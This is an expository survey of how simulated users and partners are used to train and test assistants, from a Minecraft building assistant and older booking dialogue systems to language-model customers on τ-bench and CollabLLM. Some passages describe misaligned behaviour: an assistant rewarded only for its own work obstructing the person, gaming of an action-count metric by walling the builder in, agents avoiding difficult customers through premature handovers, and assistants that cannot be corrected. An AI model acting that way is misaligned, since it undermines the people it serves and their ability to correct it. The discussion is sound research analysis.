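Six of the eight test builders were based on the same 18 recordings, which gives an advantage to assistants trained with any of those six. But the AlphaZero builder was made without the recordings, and two of the piKL-trained assistants saved it more actions than the assistant that had trained with it. This is some evidence that the piKL-trained assistants learned more than the habits of one family of builders. Every assistant increased the number of actions the PPO builder took, from 389 to between 401 and 537.

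For both the clones and piKL, the recordings of people with an assistant gave the lowest median. We might expect this if it matters that a simulated partner reacts to help as people do, but the differences are too small to be sure, since the paper's margins of error for 100 houses are around 10 actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL builder that was based on all 18 games, although another assistant had a lower median. This builder predicted people better than the other two piKL builders and worked at about a human pace, and the assistant trained with it also did well with the other builders.

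*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for language-model assistants that ask questions. The assistant plans with one model of the user, but the researchers test it with a different simulated user. This makes the test harder, but it doesn't show that either model resembles real users.

### Sixteen people build houses

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the chosen assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them what kind of assistant they had. The expert was Micah Carroll, first author of the 2019 Overcooked study, who couldn't see the target either.

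People rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the chosen assistant an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these averages. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the chosen assistant than when building alone (one-sided p < .05), but the paper shows the size of this reduction only in a chart. In simulation, the piKL builder's actions fell by about 27%, from 245 to 179.

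The study compares two ways of training an assistant, so the large lead over the imitation-trained assistant doesn't show that a realistic simulated partner is better than an unrealistic one. The imitation-trained assistant never practiced with a partner. It first learned to predict a clone's moves without seeing the target, then learned to copy the human helper in the nine assisted games. It had already built only 3% of the house in simulation, so its low rating was unsurprising.

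Only one of the eight partner-trained assistants was tested with real people, so the study can't isolate the effect of the simulated builder's realism. An assistant trained with a plain clone, or even with the AlphaZero builder, might have earned a similar rating. The assistants' ranking might not hold with real people, since the advantage of clone-trained agents in Overcooked shrank when people replaced the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained each assistant with only one builder, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a mixture of the eight would have worked as well as training with the more human-like piKL builder.

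### Learning from corrections

The chosen assistant impressed participants with how it responded to corrections. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues' study, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

The assistant deferred to the correction, although nobody had programmed it to obey corrections. The broken block was evidence that the wall should be lower. Walls in the training houses tend to be level, so the assistant presumably changed its prediction for the neighboring cells too, and removing those blocks became worth more than leaving them. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* defers for much the same reason.

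How readily the assistant defers should depend on how often its training partner made mistakes, as in the off-switch example. An assistant trained with an error-prone builder might ignore real corrections, while one trained with a faultless builder might demolish a good wall after a person makes a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't count how often the assistant responded correctly, or compare assistants trained with different builders on this behavior.

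A smaller building game shows how an assistant can become impossible to correct because it misunderstands why people act. In the example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), two blocks already form a tower, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The wide target needs both new blocks beside the tower, while the tall target needs one beside it and one on top.

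Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the target is tall, but the person wants the wide one and puts a block beside the tower. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone building the tall target alone would be equally likely to start beside the tower or on top, while someone building the wide target would have to start beside it. The robot's confidence in the tall target falls only to 67%, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put its own beside the tower, so it builds the tall target in both cases.

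Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes people choose moves with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall target could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot infers from a block beside the tower that the person wants the wide one. They prove that in this game a perfectly rational person can then get either target, whatever the robot believed at first. They didn't test the robot with real people, who may not choose their moves so carefully.

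People in Minecraft are less likely to get stuck like this because they can break a wrong block. But the piKL builders plan as if they were alone, so an assistant trained with them may miss some of what people mean to convey through their moves. The recordings of people working with a helper may partly make up for this.

### Rewarding only the assistant's own work

While trying to get PPO to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded some assistants only for their own blocks. This made the reward less noisy, and those assistants built slightly more. The researchers warn that rewarding assistants this way "could be dangerous", because an assistant may then gain by doing the work itself and stopping the person from acting.

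Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks, and the person would place 60 of them. With shared reward, the assistant gets 100 points whoever places the blocks, so it gains nothing by getting in the way. If it gets points only for its own blocks, it gets 40 by cooperating but up to 100 by obstructing the person and building everything itself. The researchers don't report seeing an assistant do this. A more realistic simulated builder wouldn't remove the incentive, and a builder that was easy to obstruct would make the tactic easier to learn.

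*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) similarly argues that the usual training methods often encourage language-model assistants to finish tasks themselves when they should leave important decisions to the person. It proposes training assistants to increase the person's ability to bring about the changes they want. With a simulated programmer, this method raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over an imitation-trained assistant.

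Counting the person's actions has a similar weakness. An assistant that walled the builder in would reduce that count, and if it then finished the house correctly, the completion rate would look good too. The participants' ratings are therefore an important check on the action count, since people would presumably notice if the assistant was keeping them from building.

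## Booking dialogues: policies trained with rule-based and learned simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues tested every Minecraft assistant with every simulated builder. Researchers working on spoken booking systems had devised this kind of test 20 years earlier because they were training policies with simulated users and suspected that their results were too good.

A task-oriented dialogue system helps someone find a restaurant, book a train or do a similar errand. It needs details, called slots, such as the type of food, area and price range. At each turn, its policy decides whether to ask for a slot, confirm one, offer something from a database or end the conversation. Developers typically give the policy 20 points for completing the task and subtract 1 point per turn. Learning takes on the order of ten thousand conversations, but a recorded collection often has only about a thousand.

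### A user with a goal and an agenda

The standard solution for many years was the agenda-based simulated user, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. It works like this:

1. The program draws a random goal. The goal has constraints, which describe the place the user wants, and requests, which are facts the user wants to know about it.
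2. It turns each constraint into something to tell the system and each request into something to ask. It stacks these items in order of priority, with a goodbye at the bottom. This stack is the agenda.
3. On each turn, the user takes one or more items off the top, usually only a few, and puts them into words.
4. The system's reply adds new items to the top, such as an answer to a question or a correction. The program then deletes duplicates and any requests the system has already met.
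5. The goal can also change. If nothing in the database fits, for example, the user may stop caring about one of the constraints.

In the paper's example, the user wants the name, address and phone number of a bar in the center of town that serves beer. The user first asks for a bar with beer, but the system mistakes this for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The user adds two items to its agenda, a correction on top and "cheap" below it, then gives only the correction and leaves the price for a later turn. When the system checks that beer is right, the user confirms it and adds that the bar should be cheap and central. The system then offers Murphy's on Main Square, which provides the name and address, so the user only has to ask for the phone number and say goodbye.

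Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities in these rules by hand, without any recorded conversations, and trained a policy with the resulting simulated user. Forty people then tried the system, which found a suitable place in 145 of 160 conversations even though it misheard about 30% of the words. A handwritten simulated user can therefore be good enough to train a useful system. The researchers didn't train a second policy with a more realistic simulated user, so we can't tell how much better that policy might have been. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, later estimated the probabilities from real users' behavior.

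### What an overly cooperative user teaches

Suppose a system needs four details to book a flight, and the simulated user always answers every question in full. A policy that asks for all four details at once and then checks them together finishes in 2 turns and earns 18 points. One that asks for one detail at a time and then checks them all takes 5 turns and earns 15, so training will favor asking for everything at once.

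If 30% of real callers hang up when they hear four questions in a row, asking for everything at once earns 0.7 × 18 − 0.3 × 1 = 12.3 points on average, while asking one question at a time still earns 15. The system trained with the simulated user has learned the wrong policy for any group of callers in which more than about 16% would hang up.

If a simulated user always accepts the first restaurant it is offered and goes straight on to the booking, the policy gets no practice with people who turn the offer down and ask what else is available.

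### The first cross-simulator tests

For *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking policies with three simulated users. All three learned from the same 697 conversations between people and hand-built booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, chose its reply using only the system's latest move. The Levin model allowed only certain replies to each system move, and the Pietquin model added a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

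Researchers at the time usually tested a policy with the same simulated user it was trained with. By that test, all three policies beat the hand-built systems. The policy trained with the bigram user scored 129.9 on average, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-built system. But when Schatzmann and colleagues tested that policy with the Pietquin user, its score fell to 62.9. The policies trained with the two more sophisticated users still did well with the bigram user.

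The bigram-trained policy failed because it often checked a detail by mentioning it in passing and waiting for a reply. The bigram user tended to reply, but the Pietquin user often said nothing, especially if the detail was correct, so the policy wasted several turns.

All three policies also began by asking for all four details at once, as in the worked example. On average they asked for more than 90% of the missing details at each point, while the hand-built systems asked for 24% to 43%. Schatzmann and colleagues expected this to overload real callers. Their cross-simulator test couldn't reveal the problem, because all three simulated users were too cooperative in the same way. The test did show that a policy can look good with the simulated user it was trained with but not with others. It is weaker evidence that a policy trained with a good simulated user will do well with people, since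 no people took part.

A more realistic user did not always produce a better policy. Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, trained a physics tutor to make students more certain of their answers by choosing between clear and vague feedback. One simulated student gave right, wrong, certain and uncertain answers about as often as real students did. Another gave each combination of correctness and certainty equally often, and a third picked its answers at random.

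The researchers tested all the policies with the realistic student. In one setup, the policy trained with the equal-odds student beat the usual level of certainty in 390 of 500 conversations, compared with 222 for the policy trained with the realistic student and 192 for the one trained with the random student. About a quarter of the possible situations never came up in the recordings, so the realistic student gave the tutor little practice with them. These results support training with varied student behavior, as long as it is not completely random. But the advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers measured average certainty, and they did not test the policies with real students.

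### A neural user and a thousand human conversations

Neural networks later made it possible to learn the user's side of a conversation, including the wording, from recordings. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues trained a neural user on 1,609 restaurant conversations, then trained five policies with it and five with an agenda-based user. The table gives the policies' average success rates in simulation.

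| Policies trained with | Tested with the neural user | Tested with the agenda-based user |
|---|---|---|
| Neural user | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based user | 45.5% | 99.5% |

The difference was much smaller with people. Paid testers had 250 conversations with each of four selected policies. They judged 91.8% and 93.4% of the conversations successful for the two neural-trained policies, and 90.0% and 88.5% for the two agenda-trained ones. The neural-trained policies' average lead of about 3 percentage points was slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. One agenda-trained policy had succeeded only 71.5% of the time with the neural user but succeeded 90.0% of the time with people. This may be partly because all the testers' goals were achievable, while the neural user sometimes asked for a restaurant that didn't exist.

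Kreyssig and colleagues also found signs that policies were learning the quirks of the neural user. After 1,000 practice conversations with the neural user, the policies' success rate with the agenda-based user was 97.3%, but after 4,000 it had fallen to 94.0%.

### When realistic-looking users train worse systems

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, made the most thorough comparison of simulated users in this period. They built six for restaurant bookings, three that followed agenda rules and three that learned what to do from recorded conversations. In each group, one user produced sentences from templates, another retrieved real people's sentences, and the third generated new ones.

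The researchers trained one system with each simulated user. Ten volunteers read simulated conversations and rated the simulated users, and 100 paid testers tried each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with half credit for a partial solution.

| Simulated user | Readers' overall rating of the user | System's success with its own training partner | System's average success with all six users | Problems solved for people |
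|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The cross-simulator average matched the testers' judgments much better than the other two measures did. Its rank correlation with those judgments, where 1 means the same order, is 0.83, compared with 0.14 for success with the training partner and −0.09 for the readers' ratings. The system trained with the simulated user that readers rated highest was one of the worst for people, while the system trained with the user they rated second lowest was one of the two best. The best system for people came second to last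 in success with its training partner. These correlations are rough because there were only six systems and the human results have margins of error of 5 to 7 points.

Shi and colleagues attributed the learned users' weakness to how rarely they asked whether there was anything else after the system made a suggestion. The agenda rules sometimes had the user ask this, but the learned users mostly followed the most common paths in the recordings. Systems trained with them therefore had little practice in responding when someone wanted another option, and succeeded only 20% to 36% of the time with the agenda-based users. Responding to such a request is a basic form of deference for a booking system, much like going along with a partner who wants tomato soup in Overcooked.

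Shi and colleagues credit the best system's success to the varied language of its training partner, which used real people's sentences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the system trained with the agenda-based user with generated sentences did equally well with people, and that user had the smallest vocabulary of the six simulated users, at 159 words.

### Pretrained language models as users

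The next simulated users were built from pretrained language models. In *GenTUS*, Lin, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained BART, an early language model, on conversations about hotels, trains and other travel services. At each turn, the resulting simulated user generated its action and its wording together. The researchers compared it with two agenda-based users that followed the same rules but worded their messages differently. They trained a policy with each of the three users, then collected 300 conversations between people and each policy. The third column averages each policy's results with all three simulated users.

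| Policy trained with | Success with its training partner | Average success with all three users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 78% | 64% | 75% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 57% | 59% | 79% |
| GenTUS | 53% | 55% | 86% |

The human results are in the reverse order of both simulated measures, though the difference between the two agenda-trained policies was not significant. The cross-simulator average, which had worked well for Shi and colleagues, would have led developers to choose the wrong policy here. Two of the three simulated test users shared the same agenda rules, but the GenTUS-trained policy would still come last if they were counted as one. That policy did best with only one simulated user, GenTUS itself.

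Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building dialogue systems. They included TUS, a learned simulated user that chooses actions but doesn't produce sentences.

| Policy trained with | Tested with the agenda-based user | Tested with TUS | Tested with GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based user | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% |
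| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% |

The GenTUS-trained policy beat the TUS-trained one even when tested with TUS, and nearly matched the agenda-trained one when tested with the agenda-based user. This fits the 2005 finding, but again no people tested the policies. Zhu and colleagues also warn that simulated users handle too much information at once better than people do, so the researchers' tools count how many things a system does per turn. Schatzmann and colleagues had seen much the same problem 17 years earlier.

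Simulated users can also mislead developers who use them only for testing. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested five systems with an agenda-based simulated user and then with paid human testers. The best system's success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%, and another's fell from 40.4% to 14%. The system that ranked last in simulation, at 27.8%, ranked second with people, at 27%. The same system ranked first in both tests, however, and the researchers still consider simulation useful early in development.

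### Methods that returned with large language models

These systems handled a narrow range of errands, so their success rates don't show how well today's assistants would perform. But several of the methods are still used. *ConvLab-3* already supports role-played users, which are now common in work on chat assistants and customer-service agents. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulated user, as in the 2005 design. Some of today's simulated customers are also overly cooperative, as earlier simulated users were.

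Some researchers also trained the simulated user by reinforcement learning. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated user and a booking system together, which raised their success with each other from 58.0% to 73.0%. Some of that gain could come from the two programs adapting to each other, as with self-play in Overcooked, but at least part of it carried over to recorded human conversations, where the system improved from 66.7% to 73.5%. Lin and colleagues used rewards to give GenTUS different personalities, including a chatty user that put more into each turn.

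*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make simulated chat users more humanlike. The simulated users also became more humanlike in task-oriented conversations, which they were not trained on. The tests measured how human the messages seemed and how closely they resembled real replies, but not whether the users completed their goals. Shi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the simulated user that readers liked best trained one of the least helpful systems.

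## Simulated customers against 451 real people on τ-bench

Earlier booking systems had only a few slots to fill, but today's customer-service agents are language models that can look up orders, change flights and arrange refunds. Developers usually test them with simulated users. Many use the benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), which has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

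The agent gets a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy to follow. A language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to learn these preferences from the conversation.

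Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The agent succeeds only if the two match and its messages included any facts the customer was supposed to find out. The score also depends on how well the customer explains the task. If the customer forgets to mention the condition about the keyboard, the agent may make the wrong exchange and fail.

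### People take the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people recruited in the United States with 31 language models as customers in the same tasks. The people followed the task instructions and talked to the same GPT-5.2-based agent as the models. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and everyone filled in a survey at the end.

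They summarized the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of these cover behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each combines several habits that a program can count, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. The score for one habit is

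100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulated customer's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Equal rates give 100. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's.

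The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst, a model specially trained to imitate people, scored 46.9. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's GPT models. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The overall score can hide large differences between its parts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates matched those with human customers as closely as the groups of people matched each other. But this simulator scored only 60.3 overall, because its style and its reactions to errors were so unlike people's. A simulated customer can apparently produce about the right success rate without behaving much like a person, at least with this one agent. The index also relies mostly on averages, so a simulator whose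 customers were all alike could still score well.

### Four differences in behavior

Simulated customers were more uniformly cooperative than people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". Given the same task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences and thanked the agent. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

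The simulated customers also tended to give all their information at once, so an agent tested with them has little need to ask good questions. In the paper's example, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real one just asks for help with "a return under Sarah". UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a user, gave 4.8 details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people gave 2.6.

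The simulators had more trouble reproducing real uncertainty. A person who wanted the same luggage set in red asked once whether that was possible. GPT-4o repeatedly expressed doubt, hoping that one email address after another would work and saying "I'm crossing my fingers". It hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3.0% and sounded certain ten times as often as people did.

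The last difference was in how customers reacted to the agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. When the agent told GPT-4o that a reservation was not for the trip GPT-4o had asked about, GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway. GPT-4o changed course like this in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and its language was less accusatory than theirs.

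This matters for deference because an agent can show that it yields to objections only if the customer objects. But the evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others. The program counted phrases such as "on second thought" in every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, and the researchers chose the example conversations to illustrate the pattern.

### Ratings from a simulated customer

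Developers also ask language models to rate the agent as a customer would. The researchers had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey for the conversations that people had rated. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

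The benchmark's own score also agreed poorly with people's ratings. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. They could not see the final database, so they may have missed a wrong exchange, but later audits also found errors in some of the benchmark's tasks and answers. Both the ratings and the database check are therefore imperfect measures of helpfulness, and a simulated customer's generous ratings add a further error.

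### Which people the simulated customer resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. Across all the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 9-point gap could easily decide which of two agents looks better if their developers tested them with different simulated customers.

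They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 selected shop tasks. The agent had succeeded in half of its attempts at these tasks when GPT-4o played the customer.

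The last column of the table shows how far the simulated success rate was from the human one, averaged over six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success | Average error of the simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
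| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers. The difference remained highly significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 of the AAVE speakers were that old. The differences between countries were not significant.

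Dialect may not be the whole explanation, because race and dialect always went together in the American groups. The errors in the last column are also less certain than the success rates. Most groups had roughly 160 conversations spread over six levels of difficulty, and the oldest AAVE group had only about 90, so even a perfect simulation would have an error of several points by chance.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this is probably because the researchers chose the tasks by sorting them on the same five attempts that they later compared with people's results. An agent that can solve a task one time in five has about a one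 in three chance of failing five times in a row, and it will then tend to do better with anyone who tries the task again.

Simulated and human conversations differed more clearly in why they failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was to blame in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Real customers misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might overlook that the agent also needs to notice when a customer is confused.

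### Frontier models and untuned models as customers

Newer frontier models still play customers who are easier for an agent to serve than real people are. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of those played by three frontier models. Two small Qwen3.5 models that had not been trained as assistants were harder to serve than real people, and the agent's success rate with them fell to about 48%. With simulators trained to act as users, including MIMESIS itself, which learned from human conversations, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

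The size of the frontier models' effect is uncertain. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their success rate with human customers is 63.6%, exactly what the 451-person study measured with a GPT-5.2 agent. If they took the figure from that study, some of the extra success with simulated customers may come from a better agent.

A simulated customer that makes the task harder is not necessarily realistic either. In the 451-person study, all four models specially trained for user simulation or human-like behavior lowered the agent's success below the human level. The researchers attributed this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. An untuned model may cause failures for the same reason, by leaving out part of the task or straying from it. A simulator could also match the human success rate because two faults cancel out, for example if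 its customers were too helpful but often forgot what they wanted.

### Making customers difficult on purpose

Developers can try to correct excessive cooperation by adding the missing behavior. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers with four kinds of difficult behavior, based on marketing research and real conversations with chatbots.

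- **Impossible requests.** A language model adds three requests to the customer's goal that the agent's tools cannot fulfill, such as choosing a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Digressions.** The customer brings up personal interests or unrelated questions, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The customer may become angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
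- **Incomplete messages.** The customer writes only a few words or sends a message before finishing it.

A separate program tracks what the customer has said to make sure the customer eventually gives the agent everything it needs for the task. If anything is still missing at the end, the researchers discard the conversation and run it again. The agent therefore can't fail simply because the customer never gave it the facts. The table shows success rates on τ-bench for three of the five agents the researchers tested, all much weaker than current models.

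| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Digressions hurt the agents' performance most. Agents busy with small talk more often failed to carry out a necessary action. Angry customers made all the agents apologize far more, which used up their limit of 30 steps and could make the customer angrier. GPT-4.1-mini handled most of the behaviors well separately, but its success rate fell to 34.6% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages.

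Difficult customers also made agents too quick to hand the conversation over to a human colleague. Shim and colleagues removed the eight tasks where a handover was the correct answer, because an agent that handed over every conversation would have passed them. Handing over is a form of deference, but here the agents seem to have used it to avoid dealing with difficult customers.

These experiments are useful for finding an agent's weaknesses, but they can't be used to predict how it will do with the public, because nobody measured how often real customers behave in these ways. Nine people compared conversations from the new simulator with ones from a simpler simulator that only had the difficult behavior described in its prompt, and they preferred the new simulator about 70% of the time. That shows which simulator seemed more realistic to readers, and the earlier restaurant study is a reason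 to be cautious about relying on such impressions.

Another problem with simply asking a language model to be difficult is that it exaggerates the instruction, an effect that Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* and call Directive Amplification. A model told to be upset may write stage directions such as "sniffling" into its messages, which no real customer would type.

The exaggeration also differs between the models that play the customer. Some of τ-bench's original tasks include a line about the customer's personality, such as being detail-oriented. When Zhu and colleagues removed these lines from the shop tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% with GPT-5-mini.

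Prompting can also make one behavior more realistic and others less so. In the 451-person study, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave simulated customers a typical first name and a home city. The simulation's error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans.

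Zhu and colleagues tried to limit exaggeration by showing the model how a real person writes. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations, each with up to 15 instructions and, where possible, examples from that user's messages. For instance, an instruction to repeat words for emphasis came with the phrase "the most the most famous food" to show the model how far to go. A GPT-4o judge found that simulated users matched the real person on 24.2% of its checks without a profile and 45.3% with one.

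When customers with these profiles were used in τ-bench, the agent's average success fell by a little over 3 points in both the shop and airline tasks, but the effect varied widely. With the model gpt-oss-20b as the customer, profiles raised success by 7.3 points in the airline tasks and lowered it by 15.5 in the shop tasks. The profiles also came from people using a general chatbot, who may write differently when they contact a company about a problem with an order.

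### A check from clothes shopping

The participants in the τ-bench studies acted out someone else's errand. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes as if shopping for themselves. Without telling them, the researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad recommender that misread keywords and dwelt on trivial details. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it.

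This design can test how simulated shoppers react to an assistant they have never encountered. One simulator had only a prompt, which allowed it to leave if it became too annoyed. Another was given three similar human conversations before each message, and a third was a Gemini model trained on the human conversations. For the test, the two simulators that relied on human data used only conversations with the good recommender.

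With the bad recommender, the prompted shopper stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to a summary by Meshi and Goldman (2026), also titled *ConvApparel*. The other two became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Human data therefore seems to have taught them something about how shoppers react to a bad assistant, as well as how they write to a competent one.

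The simulated customers still didn't write like people. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Realistic reactions probably matter more than realistic wording to an agent that has to notice when it is failing.

How well the simulators reproduced frustration is less certain, because a language model judged it from the text. The model's judgments correlated only weakly with the feelings shoppers reported (0.17 for both frustration and satisfaction, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Human readers did no better, at 0.12 for frustration and 0.16 for satisfaction, but they agreed much more closely with the model. Both were judging how frustrated a shopper sounded, and some shoppers were presumably more annoyed than their messages suggested.

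## Chat assistants trained with role-played and learned users

The τ-bench and shopping studies used simulated customers to test agents that were already trained. Developers also train chat assistants with simulated users, usually role-played ones, and human studies of how well this works have had mixed results. In the most controlled experiment so far, people saw no improvement in an assistant trained with a role-played user, but they preferred one trained with a user model that had learned from real users' messages.

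### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Chat assistants usually learn from ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only one reply tends to prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, so this training encourages an assistant to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *CollabLLM* by scoring each reply according to how the conversation might continue.

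1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
2. A simulated user responds, and the two continue for up to two more turns. The program repeats this three times, because the conversation can go differently each time.
3. A formula scores each continuation, and the reply gets the average score.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The score for a conversation is

S − min(λT, 1) + J

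S measures how well the result meets the user's goal. In the writing task, it compares the draft with an article that the simulated user has in mind. T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty for each token. At the λ used for the writing task, the penalty for 2,000 tokens is 0.2 points. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

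GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had access to the target article but was prompted to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and not copy from the article.

In one coding example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately wrote code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and its final version was still wrong. The trained assistant first asked which method to use and how to handle errors, and its final code passed every test. A judge that rated only the first reply preferred the immediate code, but a score that accounted for later turns was much higher for the questions.

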